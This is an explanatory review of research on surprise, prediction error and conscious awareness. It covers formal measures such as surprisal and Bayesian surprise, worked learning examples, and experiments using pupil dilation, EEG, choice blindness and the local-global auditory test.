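# Surprise and conscious awareness: does learning from novelty track the noticing of violated expectations?

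## What are surprise, prediction error and noticing?

Surprise is the feeling that an unexpected event produces. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists also use the word for the size of the gap between what a brain or a program predicted and what then happened. Many forms of learning depend on this gap, and a larger gap leaves the learner more to correct. People sometimes notice the gap and feel surprised. Whether learning goes along with noticing, or much of it happens without noticing, is an empirical question. That question is hard to ask when one word covers the gap, the learning and the feeling.

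*Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* (Wilkinson, 2014) distinguishes surprise, which belongs to the person, from "surprisal", which belongs to the brain. The paper draws on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain continually guesses at the causes of its sensory input and revises its guesses to reduce prediction error. In Wilkinson's example, a woman looks out of her window and is astonished to see an elephant on the lawn. Yet she recognises it as an elephant straight away, which on this theory means her brain has already found the hypothesis that fits the input and has little error left to reduce. Wilkinson also describes the reverse case, using binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other and the viewer sees them alternately. Someone who has done the task before finds the switching unremarkable,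 although according to the theory her brain switches because neither hypothesis keeps the error down for long.

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the split is only apparent. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, he gives the example of a magician who pulls away a cover to reveal an elephant on a stage. Rough visual cues suggest an elephant, the eyes move to where a trunk should be, the trunk is there, and the brain settles on an elephant because no other hypothesis fits such reliable evidence so well. A moment earlier, however, the same brain rated an elephant as very improbable. Clark suggests that the feeling of surprise may preserve this information, which would otherwise be lost once the brain had its answer. De Brigard (2012), in *Predictive memory and the surprising gap*, had already argued that an earlier version of Clark's reconciliation was too quick. People's judgements of how often things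 happen do not always match how often they do happen. The probabilities a person would give and those her perceptual system uses may therefore change separately, and they may differ even when she feels no surprise.

The elephant example proves less than it seems to. By the time the woman is astonished, her brain has identified the elephant and no prediction error is left. But the elephant was still wildly improbable given what she expected a moment before, so surprisal measured against that expectation was high too. Similarly, in rivalry, a practised viewer expects the picture to switch even if her visual system fails to predict the input from one of her eyes. Both cases are compatible with the view that felt surprise quite closely follows errors against the person's own expectations. They do show that a claim about "surprise" has no definite meaning until it specifies whose prediction failed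 and when.

### Four quantities

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) gathers 18 mathematical definitions of surprise into one framework. Three kinds of quantity from that collection are enough here, along with a measure of novelty.

A prediction error is the difference between what a system received (y) and what it predicted (ŷ), or y − ŷ. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* (den Ouden, Kok and de Lange, 2012) distinguishes signed from unsigned errors. A signed error includes the direction of the difference, for instance whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Certain dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain signal this kind of error. They fire more when a reward is better than expected, do not change their firing when it matches the expectation, and fall silent when an expected reward fails to arrive. An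 unsigned error, |y − ŷ|, includes only the size of the difference. Errors in perception are usually unsigned, because a sight can be more or less unexpected without being better or worse than expected.

Surprisal is the improbability of an event under a model:

surprisal = −log₂ P(y | x)

Here x is the cue, meaning whatever the system uses to predict y. An event that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisal and prediction error are different quantities, but they often move in step. When a system's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width, for example, the squared error rises whenever surprisal rises, and no experiment of the usual kind could tell which of the two a brain signal follows. (Designers of curiosity-driven programs, which earn a reward for meeting what they failed to predict, often use the squared error.)

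Bayesian surprise measures how far an event shifts a system's beliefs. Let π(θ) be the weight that the system gives to each hypothesis θ about how the world works. Then

Bayesian surprise = Σ π_before(θ) · log₂ [π_before(θ) / π_after(θ)]

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. The expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the event leaves every belief where it was. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out a difference in causal order that is easy to miss. In learning by error correction, the error comes before the update and drives it. Bayesian surprise comes after the update and measures its size. It is a result of learning, and to treat it as the cause would be to get things backwards.

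They illustrate the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise with a television that shows only static. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so every frame has a very high surprisal, however long the viewer watches. But the viewer's beliefs about the television soon stop changing, so Bayesian surprise falls towards zero.

Novelty is different because it does not depend on any prediction. *Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) defines it as unfamiliarity. One of its formulas is −log P_f(y), where P_f(y) is roughly the share of past observations in which y occurred, regardless of the cue x. In a sequence that alternates between a red square and a red circle, a blue triangle is both unexpected and unfamiliar, while a red circle in the wrong place is unexpected but familiar. If the sequence then changes to blue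 squares and blue triangles, the viewer may well expect the second triangle, though she has hardly ever seen one. Recordings cited in the review give the distinction some physiological support. A population of neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded strongly to new images, but not to familiar images that broke a highly predictable pattern.

None of these formulas includes a feeling, and the researchers who use them acknowledge this. Barto and colleagues use "surprise" to mean the conditions that elicit the emotion, not the emotion itself. In the taxonomy, Modirshanechi and colleagues start from the dictionary definition of surprise as a feeling or emotion excited by something unexpected. They write that their prediction-based measures come close to this definition if one neglects the words "feeling" and "emotion". Some definitions are meant to be closer to experience and add a term for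 confidence, on the reasoning that an error should surprise a learner more when she was surer of the prediction. But these measures still describe when a person should feel surprised, and other methods are needed to find out whether she does.

### A worked example

Suppose a tone is followed by a striped pattern that tilts right 75% of the time and left 25% of the time. For a learner who knows these probabilities, a right tilt has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.42 bits, and a left tilt −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits.

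How might the learner have acquired the odds? The best-known answer is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner devised for animal conditioning:

ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − V)

V_i is the strength with which cue i predicts the outcome, and ΔV_i is the change in that strength after one trial. V is the total expectation from all the cues present, λ is the value the outcome supports, α_i reflects how salient cue i is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. With only one cue, we can combine α and β into a single learning rate, here 0.1.

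If a right tilt is coded as 1 and a left tilt as −1, the correct expectation after the tone is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. If the pattern then tilts left, the error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The learner multiplies this error by 0.1, so the expectation falls by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.35. A right tilt would have produced an error of +0.5 and raised the expectation to 0.55. Since right tilts are three times as common, the small rises and large falls cancel on average, and the expectation keeps fluctuating around 0.5. With a fixed learning rate, a left tilt on the four-hundredth trial still lowers the expectation by about 0.15.

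A Bayesian learner behaves differently because it tracks how much evidence its belief rests on. Suppose its belief about the chance of a left tilt is a beta distribution, the usual choice for two outcomes, and is based only on the tilts it has already seen. The table shows the effect of one more left tilt at three stages of training.

| Right and left tilts seen so far | Surprisal of the next left tilt | Bayesian surprise of the next left tilt |
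|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 30 and 10 | 2 bits | 0.055 bits |
| 300 and 100 | 2 bits | 0.0054 bits |

The surprisal stays at 2 bits because a left tilt remains a one-in-four event however well the learner knows it. The Bayesian surprise falls about tenfold with every tenfold increase in experience. This fall follows from a result in the taxonomy that, in a world whose rules stay fixed, Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal of the outcome averaged over all the learner's hypotheses, minus its surprisal under the learner's overall prediction. After four trials the hypotheses still vary widely, with some making a left tilt likely and others making it very rare. Their average surprisal is about 2.65 bits, which is 0.65 more than the surprisal under the overall prediction. After 400 trials almost all the weight lies on hypotheses that put the chance close to one in four, so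 the average surprisal is close to 2 bits and the difference is almost zero.

This holds only if the learner assumes the rule is permanent. In *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, people had to judge whether a shape or a tone currently predicted whether they would win or lose money. The relevant cue was right 90% of the time, but which cue was relevant changed five or six times in a session of 60 trials. An unexpected loss could therefore be a chance exception or the first sign of a switch. When rules can change, a rare outcome may keep shifting beliefs long after the learner has estimated the odds correctly.

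Adding a second tone to the example separates surprisal from novelty. If the second tone sounds as often as the first and is followed by a left tilt 75% of the time, each tilt appears on half the trials over the whole session. By the frequency formula, each tilt then has a novelty of 1 bit, whichever tone came before it. A left tilt after the first tone still has a surprisal of 2 bits.

### Error, learning and noticing

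Learning theorists adopted the language of surprise early. In the 1960s Leon Kamin found that once an animal has learned that one stimulus predicts, say, a puff of air to the eye, it learns little about a second stimulus that later accompanies the first. He proposed that the puff no longer surprised the animal, and that without surprise it did no "mental work". Rescorla and Wagner put the point more generally in a passage that Barto and colleagues reproduce: "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". Their equation gives the same result without referring to mental work. The first stimulus already brings V up to λ, so the bracket is zero and the second stimulus gains nothing. The equation also has no term for whether the animal noticed something. In the worked example, the expectation drops to 0.35 whether the person gasps at the left tilt or is thinking about something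 else.

The error signal is the −1.5. The learning is the change it causes, from 0.5 to 0.35. The noticing is the person's awareness that the pattern went against an expectation. In principle, one can occur without another. A well-trained Bayesian learner registers 2 bits of surprisal at its hundred-and-first left tilt but learns almost nothing from it. Likewise, a person may notice every left tilt as unusual and have nothing left to learn from it. Or her expectation may drift from trial to trial and affect how quickly she responds, even though she would deny that the tone predicts anything. Psychologists call this last kind of knowledge implicit because it shows in behaviour but the person cannot report it, as she could with explicit knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out how often error signals, learning and noticing separate in practice.

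Noticing a violation is also different from being aware of the stimulus. The person may see the left-tilted stripes clearly and have no idea that anything was amiss, because she never picked up the rule or was not thinking of it. Conceivably, she could also sense that something was off without clearly seeing what it was. An experiment that hides a pattern from awareness by flashing it very briefly tests whether the brain can process a stimulus the person does not see, while one that shows the pattern openly but hides the rule tests whether the brain can process a violation the person does not notice. Both are often called "unconscious prediction error", but the results of one do not carry over to the other without further argument.

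Philosophers also distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. The woman at the window has both, since she can tell someone that there is an elephant outside and her astonishment feels a certain way. Philosophers disagree about whether one can occur without the other. For the study of surprise, the difficulty is mainly practical. Experimenters test noticing as a matter of access, but felt surprise is by definition an experience, and they can study it only through what the person can say or do about it.

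### Measures of awareness and signals of surprise

The oldest way to find out whether people noticed something is to ask them, after a block of trials, whether they saw anything unusual or can state the rule. But people forget, and cautious people keep vague suspicions to themselves, so a "no" is weak evidence that they noticed nothing at the time. Asking after every trial avoids the forgetting, but it makes participants aware that there is something to look for.

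Ratings give more detail than yes-or-no answers. A participant may rate how clearly she saw the pattern or how surprised she felt. In the study *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise*, 85 people rated their surprise with a slider. Clarity and surprise ratings measure different things, because a high clarity rating doesn't indicate whether a participant noticed a violation.

Confidence ratings are a less direct way to measure noticing. The participant answers a question that has a right answer, then rates how sure she is. If she does better than chance but is no surer when right than when wrong, her knowledge guides her choices without her being able to tell that it does. Researchers often treat this as a mark of implicit knowledge. The usual score is the type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen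 wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a participant gives three correct answers with confidence 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong answers with confidence 3 and 1, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in four pairs, lower confidence in one, and the same confidence in one, so the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 would mean that her confidence was uninformative. The score is a measure of metacognition, a system's monitoring of its own states and performance. It tends to rise as the task gets easier, so a fair comparison has to hold accuracy steady. It also measures insight into one's own answers, which amounts to noticing a violation only if the question was about the violation.

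Brain and body signals are useful because they don't require an answer from the participant. Three are common in this field. One is the mismatch negativity, which appears in EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp, usually within a quarter of a second. In the standard experiment, a person hears a run of identical tones with an occasional different one, and the different tone produces a larger negative deflection. The signal doesn't require a physical change in the sound, although researchers first thought it was a response to one. Den Ouden and colleagues recount that when listeners expect a series of rising tones, two identical tones in a row produce a mismatch negativity. Sensory areas even respond when an expected stimulus doesn't arrive, which is hard to explain except as a failed prediction.

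The P3b is a later, positive deflection that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is strongest towards the back of the head. It has long been a candidate sign of conscious access. But it belongs to a wider family of responses, the P300, whose size researchers also compare with formal measures of surprise. A larger P3b after a rare tone might reflect the tone's rarity, the listener's change in belief, noticing the tone, or preparing to report it.

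Pupil dilation is the easiest of the three to record. In constant light, pupil size reflects the activity of the brain's arousal system, and unexpected events tend to widen the pupil. In *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*, Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) tested whether dilation follows information gain, another name for Bayesian surprise. In one task, which resembles the worked example, 24 people saw a visual cue and then pressed a button to predict the tilt of a striped pattern before it appeared. The pattern tilted one way on 80% of trials. In both this task and a second one that used pairs of letters and colours, information gain explained a significant part of the pupil's response soon after the outcome. However, whether the pupil widened or narrowed as information gain rose depended on the context. An earlier study that they cite found the same reversal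 between people, with the pupil widening as information gain rose in those who did the task poorly and narrowing in those who did it well. A wide pupil on a given trial is therefore not a reliable sign of a large shift in belief, and it is even weaker evidence that the person noticed anything.

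## Can the brain register a violated expectation that the person does not notice?

Researchers have looked for brain responses to unnoticed violations by hiding either the surprising stimulus or the rule it breaks. Studies using each method have found such responses in healthy, awake people. Other, superficially similar experiments found that the response weakens or vanishes without awareness or attention.

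### Changes too faint to see

Rowe, Tsuchiya and Garrido (2020), in *Detecting (Un)seen Change*, asked 28 students to watch a stream of letters and press a key whenever a letter appeared twice in a row. The students had to ignore a cloud of 750 dots moving around the letters. Sometimes half of the dots moved in a common direction, which is easy to see. At other times only 5% did, and most people cannot make out the direction at that level. The common direction changed after every five to eight half-second displays. Each student was shown about 136 changes at each level while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response.

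The researchers then checked what the students could see. They removed the letters, gave each student nearly twice as long to look, and asked them to pick the direction of the dots from four options. They excluded three students who could identify the direction of the weak motion or could not identify that of the strong motion, two others who had done badly at the letter task, and four whose data files were corrupted, which left 19. In these students, an unseen change produced a visual version of the mismatch negativity over the back left of the head, about 150 milliseconds after the dots changed direction. A visible change produced a later and more widespread response, between about 275 and 400 milliseconds.

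The visible changes produced no early response, which is odd because a strong change should trigger any response that a weak one does. Rowe and colleagues suggest that attention to the visible motion delayed the response, or that neurons in a motion-sensitive area had adapted more strongly to the visible motion, which masked an early signal. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Weak and strong motion also differ physically, so the experiment cannot show that awareness delayed the response.

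Adaptation may also explain part of the response to unseen changes. Neurons tuned to rightward motion respond less as the dots keep moving right. If the dots then turn upwards, neurons that have not adapted respond, and the total response grows even without any prediction. In a model of the connections between brain areas that Rowe and colleagues fitted to their recordings, this release from adaptation partly explained both responses. The early response is therefore good evidence that the brain registered the change, but weaker evidence that the change violated an expectation.

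The visibility check was also fairly lenient. It included only 30 trials with weak motion, so a student would need roughly 13 right answers to count as seeing the motion, when guessing would give seven or eight. In a second check, eight students pressed a key whenever they had even a feeling that the direction had changed. The researchers scored them with d′, which measures how well someone tells changes from non-changes and is zero when they can't tell them apart at all. The average was 2.77 for strong motion and −0.47 for weak motion, but the eight scores varied so much that the true average for weak motion could be as high as about 0.9. On the other hand, the students were looking for motion in both checks, whereas during the recording they were busy with letters.

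Nobody asked the students whether they noticed the strong changes during the letter task. We therefore know only that the later response followed changes they could have noticed, and they may have missed some of them.

The evidence from pupil size is less consistent. In *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays*, observers searched for a change that they sometimes failed to find. In the first experiment, their pupils were larger when they missed a change than when there was none. In the second, the difference was small and not significant. The two experiments' results did not differ reliably, so the second is weak evidence against the first, but together they give only modest support for a pupil response to unnoticed changes.

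### Rules that people cannot report

The other method leaves the stimulus in full view. In *Pupil-linked arousal responds to unconscious surprisal*, Alamia, VanRullen and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments in which some stimuli were more likely than others to follow the one before. Participants were unaware of these probabilities, which were irrelevant to their task, but their pupils still widened after an improbable transition. An EEG response over the middle of the head, similar to the mismatch negativity, accompanied the widening. Becker, Korn and Blank (2024), who looked for a similar effect with sounds in *Pupil diameter as an indicator of sound pair familiarity*, report that the 2019 stimuli were four letters shown one per second and that participants could not reproduce the regularities.

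The effect depended on attention. An early report of this work, *Implicit statistical learning and pupil size* (Alamia, Olivier and Zénon, 2014), described one experiment in which people simply stared at the letters and another in which they attended either to the letters or to a cross that marked where to look. In preliminary results, pupils responded only when people attended to the letters. The speed of the sequence, from 1.3 to 4 letters per second, made no apparent difference. In the 2019 experiments, the response also appeared only when people attended to the stimulus.

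People who cannot say which letters tend to follow which may still find a particular letter slightly odd, just as a listener may hear a wrong note in a style of music she could not describe. A test of whether people know the rule would not detect this feeling. "Unconscious surprisal" is a fair name for improbability under a model that the brain has learned and the person cannot report, but it leaves open whether the improbable letters felt odd.

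The method also needs a rule that people will not notice. In *Modality-general sensitivity of pupil responses to regularity violations*, Basgol, Raab and colleagues (2026) had people watch for gaps in the path of a white dot that jumped around a grid. Their pupils widened when a repeating path broke down. But the researchers had chosen a display that helps such paths stand out, so the viewers may well have noticed the breaks.

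### Masked feedback and unattended pictures

de Gee, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*, hid the news that a decision had been wrong. Thirty-two people judged which way a faint striped patch tilted, and pressed a key that also recorded whether they were sure. The researchers made the patch just faint enough to keep them right about 71% of the time. A second or two later, the Dutch word for "correct" or "error" appeared for 30 milliseconds. On half the trials scrambled letters came straight after the word and made it hard to see.

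The confidence judgement helps separate surprise from a response to simply being wrong. Someone who was sure of her answer should be more surprised to learn that it was wrong than someone who was guessing, and less surprised to learn that it was right. When people could see the word, this pattern appeared in both pupil size and the slow wave, a late EEG response measured between 500 and 800 milliseconds after the word. It appeared in neither when the scrambled letters hid the word. The pupil still widened a little more after errors than after correct answers, but confidence made no detectable difference.

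The influence of confidence on the pupil differed reliably between visible and masked feedback in a direct comparison (p = 0.020), which supports this contrast. The influence of confidence on the slow wave did not differ reliably (p = 0.112). The slow-wave results show only that the general difference between errors and correct answers shrank, which is a weaker claim about surprise.

The masked words did have some effect, since in a separate task they sped up responses to pleasant or unpleasant words that matched them in tone. When people had to guess which masked word had appeared, they were right 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The masking was therefore incomplete, and we can't safely call the remaining pupil effect unconscious. The word may not even have caused the effect. Feedback was always truthful, so "error" appeared only after real errors, which people can sometimes sense without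 being told.

Richter and de Lange (2019), in *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, varied attention while keeping the stimuli visible. Their participants first saw pairs of object pictures in which the first picture predicted the second. The next day they viewed the pictures in a brain scanner, and some of the second pictures came from the wrong pair. In one task they judged whether the second object was electronic. In the other they ignored the objects and classified a small character at the centre of the screen. In the 34 people analysed, unexpected objects produced a stronger response than expected ones in three visual areas, but only when people attended to the objects. The difference between the two tasks was reliable in all three areas.

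In this experiment, the evidence that attention matters comes from the brain imaging. The pupil results show a similar pattern but don't establish a role for attention. When participants attended to the objects, their pupils were wider after unexpected ones, from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds after the picture appeared. When they attended elsewhere, there was no significant difference. But a significant effect in only one condition does not show that the conditions differ, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between them (p = 0.393).

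### Why the results conflict

De Gee and colleagues point out that their result does not contradict the letter-sequence result. Participants in the letter-sequence study saw every stimulus and were unaware only of the probabilities, whereas masking hid the event that was supposed to surprise people.

The computations also differ. The brain can learn the odds of a letter sequence from the sequence alone, but surprise at feedback depends on combining the meaning of a word with how sure the person was about a choice made seconds earlier. De Gee and colleagues suggest that this requires signals to pass back and forth between higher and lower brain areas, which mainly happens with stimuli that people can consciously see. They propose that a quick forward sweep through the brain survives masking and is enough for the priming effect, but not for surprise that takes confidence into account.

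People ignored the moving dots in one experiment and the object pictures in another, yet only the dots produced a detectable response to the unexpected. When dots keep moving the same way, people come to expect that direction within seconds, and neural fatigue alone can produce a response when the run ends. A picture from the wrong pair is as familiar as the right one, so only a learned association makes it unexpected. *Pupillary dilation response reflects surprising moments in music* (Liao, Yoneya and colleagues, 2018) describes an older experiment in which an occasional burst of noise among repeated tones widened listeners' pupils whether or not they attended to the sounds. The noise differs physically from the tones, so it stands out without any learned pairing. The brain may therefore need little attention to register a break in repetition, but more to register a violation of a learned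 association. A proper test would vary attention and the type of violation within one experiment.

People had to attend to the objects, but they do not seem to have needed to attend to the rule that predicted them. In an earlier experiment by Richter and de Lange's group, people looked for upside-down pictures, a task the pairings did not help with. Unexpected objects still produced stronger responses in the visual areas.

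### From "not reported" to "not noticed"

Researchers often conclude that someone didn't notice a violation mainly because she didn't report one. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, explains why this inference is risky. On each trial, a person has some internal evidence that something was wrong. The amount varies, even when nothing was wrong, and she reports a violation only when it exceeds a criterion. Two people with the same evidence may have different criteria, for instance because one is more worried about looking foolish.

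Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when nothing is wrong and on 1.5 when an expectation is violated. With a criterion of 0.75, a person reports 77% of violations and raises a false alarm on 23% of normal trials. With a criterion of 2.5, she reports only 16% of violations and almost never raises a false alarm. Her ability to tell violations from normal trials is the same in both cases, but the average evidence on the violations she fails to report rises from about 0.17 with the lower criterion to 1.21 with the higher one. If her pupils widen as the evidence increases, they will be wider on "unnoticed" violations the more cautious she is, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for an unconscious response.

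Research on how people detect their own mistakes has the same difficulty. After an error, EEG typically shows an early negative wave (the error-related negativity) and a later positive one (the error positivity). De Gee and colleagues cite several studies of how these waves relate to awareness. In one, from 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues told people to look away from a stimulus that tends to draw the eyes. People sometimes glanced at it without realising. The early wave followed both unnoticed and noticed errors, while the later wave was larger for noticed errors. This suggests the brain can detect an error before, or without, the person becoming aware of it.

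In 2013, Lucie Charles and colleagues found that when masking kept people from seeing the number they had to judge, the early wave disappeared, yet people could still guess better than chance whether they had made an error. In 2015, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung found that the later wave grows gradually as people go from certain they were right to certain they were wrong. If awareness of an error comes in degrees, some of the errors that people call unnoticed in a yes-or-no report may be errors they half suspected.

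### Choice blindness

In choice blindness, people accept an outcome they did not choose and give reasons for it. In the original experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They reported only 13% of the swaps. Many psychologists concluded that people know less about their own choices than they think.

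Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They ran the task on a computer instead of using sleight of hand. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on 30 trials. On eight of these, the computer presented the rejected photograph as their choice. The participants looked at it for five seconds while a camera recorded their pupils, and then explained the choice aloud. Nobody encouraged them to report anything strange.

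The participants remarked on 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. The participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not remarked on. The ten people who had never remarked on a swap did as well on this test as the rest. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. People who had reported only some of the swaps often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

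People also became more likely to remark on a swap with each further one, much as they would if they were relaxing a strict criterion for reporting. Only 10 of the 41 remarked on the first swap, although 31 identified it later. Remarks were also more likely when people had been more confident in their original choice. One participant told the experimenter that there had been earlier doubts, "but this time I'm very sure". Over the same trials, people's pupils responded slightly less to swaps, so the rate of reporting is a poor guide to how surprised they were.

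On average, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, and the widening did not differ reliably between swaps that people reported at once and those they identified only later. A simple classifier using only pupil size distinguished swapped from unswapped trials with 65.5% accuracy, but it distinguished reported from unreported swaps with 51% accuracy, no better than chance.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of "covert detection", meaning that people notice the swap but do not say so. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wide pupils on unreported swaps, but its researchers interpreted them as a sign of mental effort without awareness. Pupil size cannot show which interpretation is right, because effort also widens the pupil and, as Colizoli and colleagues found, the relation between pupil size and information gain varies with the task. On some trials,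 a person who hardly preferred one picture to the other may simply change her mind when she sees the rejected one again, and so have little reason to protest.

The memory test favours covert detection, but someone who has just learned about the swaps can look at a pair, recall which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain, and realise for the first time that they were different. People's answers before the researchers revealed the trick are better evidence. When asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed choices. So most people had noticed that swaps were happening, although nobody can show that they noticed each one at the time.

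The case is weaker with faces. In the second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white photographs of women. They remarked on 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not remarked on. Their pupils widened even on swaps that they neither reported nor identified. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or their brains may have registered a mismatch that they never became aware of. The results fit both explanations, and the photographs yielded too few usable pupil recordings of such trials (16) to decide between them. Choice blindness therefore gives a strong reason not to assume that people missed a swap because they did not mention it, but it does not rule out that the brain can register a mismatch without awareness.

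### Learning that people cannot report

Evidence for unnoticed learning can also come from responses to a repeating pattern, not only from single violations. Binda, Terzo and colleagues (2025), in *Pupillometric signature of implicit learning of statistical regularities*, showed 14 people two arrays of short lines per second. In some sessions the arrays came in fixed pairs, so that two lines always preceded twelve, for example, and four preceded fifty. A new pair began every second, and the participants' pupils developed a matching rhythm that was absent when the order was random. In people attending to the number of lines, the rhythm was statistically reliable in under three minutes. The rhythm did not appear when the numbers in a pair were too close to tell apart easily.

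None of the participants said they had noticed anything different about the sequences. A single question after the sessions is a weak test of awareness, but the speed of the display makes their answer believable. The rhythm also appeared when people attended to the slant of the lines instead of their number, though attention to number produced stronger learning in the second half of the experiment. People were watching the arrays in both tasks, so this is consistent with the letter experiments, where the response disappeared once people stopped attending to the letters altogether. The rhythm is not enough to show a prediction error, because the predictable second array and the unpredictable start of the next pair both came once a second, and Binda and colleagues acknowledge that either could have driven the pupil.

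Becker and colleagues used a stricter test of what people knew. In the second of their two experiments, 31 people heard voices in fixed pairs, without being told that there was any structure. Their pupils did not respond to the pairs during the sequence. Afterwards they heard some of the real pairs along with false ones made from the same voices, and had to judge which were familiar. They were right 52% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Yet their pupils widened more after the false pairs, and pupil size did not depend on their answers. Reluctance to answer cannot explain this result, because everyone had to answer on every trial. The test may still have missed a little reportable knowledge. In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 other people about the pairs in advance and still found no pupil response to them during the sequence. The lack of a pupil response therefore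 does not prove that someone has failed to learn the pairs, or even that they don't know about them.

The evidence for unnoticed learning is firmer than the evidence for unnoticed errors. People's pupils can show that they have learned a regularity they cannot report. To demonstrate an unnoticed error, a researcher needs a response to the violation that adaptation cannot explain and a sensitive measure of whether the person noticed that same violation. None of these experiments fully provides both, and none shows that an unnoticed error caused learning. De Gee and colleagues came closest to testing this by examining people's behavior on the trial after each piece of feedback. A larger slow wave was associated with a slower and more accurate next answer after visible feedback, but they found no such link after masked feedback.

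## Does detecting a broken pattern require consciousness?

A fair test of whether the brain registers a break in repetition more easily than a violation of a learned rule has to compare the two using the same stimuli. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues designed such a test, the local-global test, in 2009. It uses only two sounds, arranged to form one pattern that lasts less than a second and another that a listener can learn only over many seconds. Researchers have since used it with people who were distracted, asleep, under anaesthesia or unable to communicate after a brain injury.

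### How the local-global test works

On each trial the listener hears five brief tones in about two-thirds of a second. The first four are the same, and the fifth either matches them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB). A block of trials opens with several repetitions of one sequence to establish it as the norm. The experimenter then plays that sequence on about 80% of trials and the other on the rest. The common sequence is AAAAA in some blocks and AAAAB in others.

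| Common sequence in the block | Sequence played | Does the fifth tone differ from the first four? | Does the sequence break the block's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | No | No |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |

In the last row, the violation is a sequence of five identical tones. A listener can find it odd only if she remembers that earlier sequences ended differently. Adaptation, which complicated the experiment with moving dots, should weaken the response to the fifth tone, so it cannot easily explain a larger response.

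To isolate the local effect, researchers compare AAAAB with AAAAA across both kinds of block. Each sequence is common in one block and rare in the other, so rarity cancels out. To isolate the global effect, they compare rare sequences with common ones, again across both kinds of block, so the change of tone cancels out. These comparisons fully separate the two effects only if the effects add together without interacting. *Arousal State-Dependence of Interactions Between Short- and Long-Term Auditory Novelty Responses* describes a rare AAAAB as a "double surprise", because it breaks both patterns at once, and cites evidence that the two responses interact.

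Surprisal shows how much the two patterns differ. In an AAAAB block, 80% of the sequences contain three steps from A to A and one from A to B, while 20% contain four steps from A to A. Overall, B follows A on one step in five. For a learner that remembers only the previous tone, a final B has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits, and a final A only 0.3 bits. For a learner that knows the whole sequence, these figures are reversed. A brain may contain both learners, in which case one expects a tone that the other does not.

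### The late response and awareness

Bekinschtein and colleagues found that a local change produced a mismatch negativity in the auditory cortex, whether people were attending to the sounds or busy with a visual task. A break in the global rule produced a P3b, which began after about 250 milliseconds and involved a wide network of frontal and parietal areas. Only people who were attentive and aware of the violations showed the P3b, and it disappeared when the visual task distracted them.

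The researchers also tested eight patients who could not communicate, and only the conscious ones showed a global response. The group later recorded 49 such patients and again found the response almost exclusively in the conscious ones. Doctors had diagnosed the very few exceptions as vegetative, meaning awake but with no sign of awareness. These patients began to show signs of awareness within days, and the researchers suspect that they had been conscious all along. That is plausible, because a bedside examination can miss faint signs. But reclassifying the exceptions makes the rule hard to refute, and a recovering brain might instead regain the global response shortly before it regains consciousness.

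Distraction does not always remove the response. In *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, Marti, Thibault and Dehaene found that their attentive participants learned the long-range rule while doing a visual task that had been expected to abolish the response. A second task apparently prevents people from learning the rule only if it leaves them too little attention for the sounds.

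Quirins, Marois and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation*, ran a slower version of the test while recording pupil size. Sixty people counted the sequences that broke the global rule, and their pupils widened after these sequences but not after local changes. To rule out the effort of counting as the cause, the researchers had 38 of the 60 first listen without any task, then asked them what they had heard. During this first listening, on average, only the pupils of the 22 who could describe the global rule widened after violations. The other 16 showed the response later, once they knew the rule and were counting. A second laboratory found the same split among 48 people who heard syllables instead of tones.

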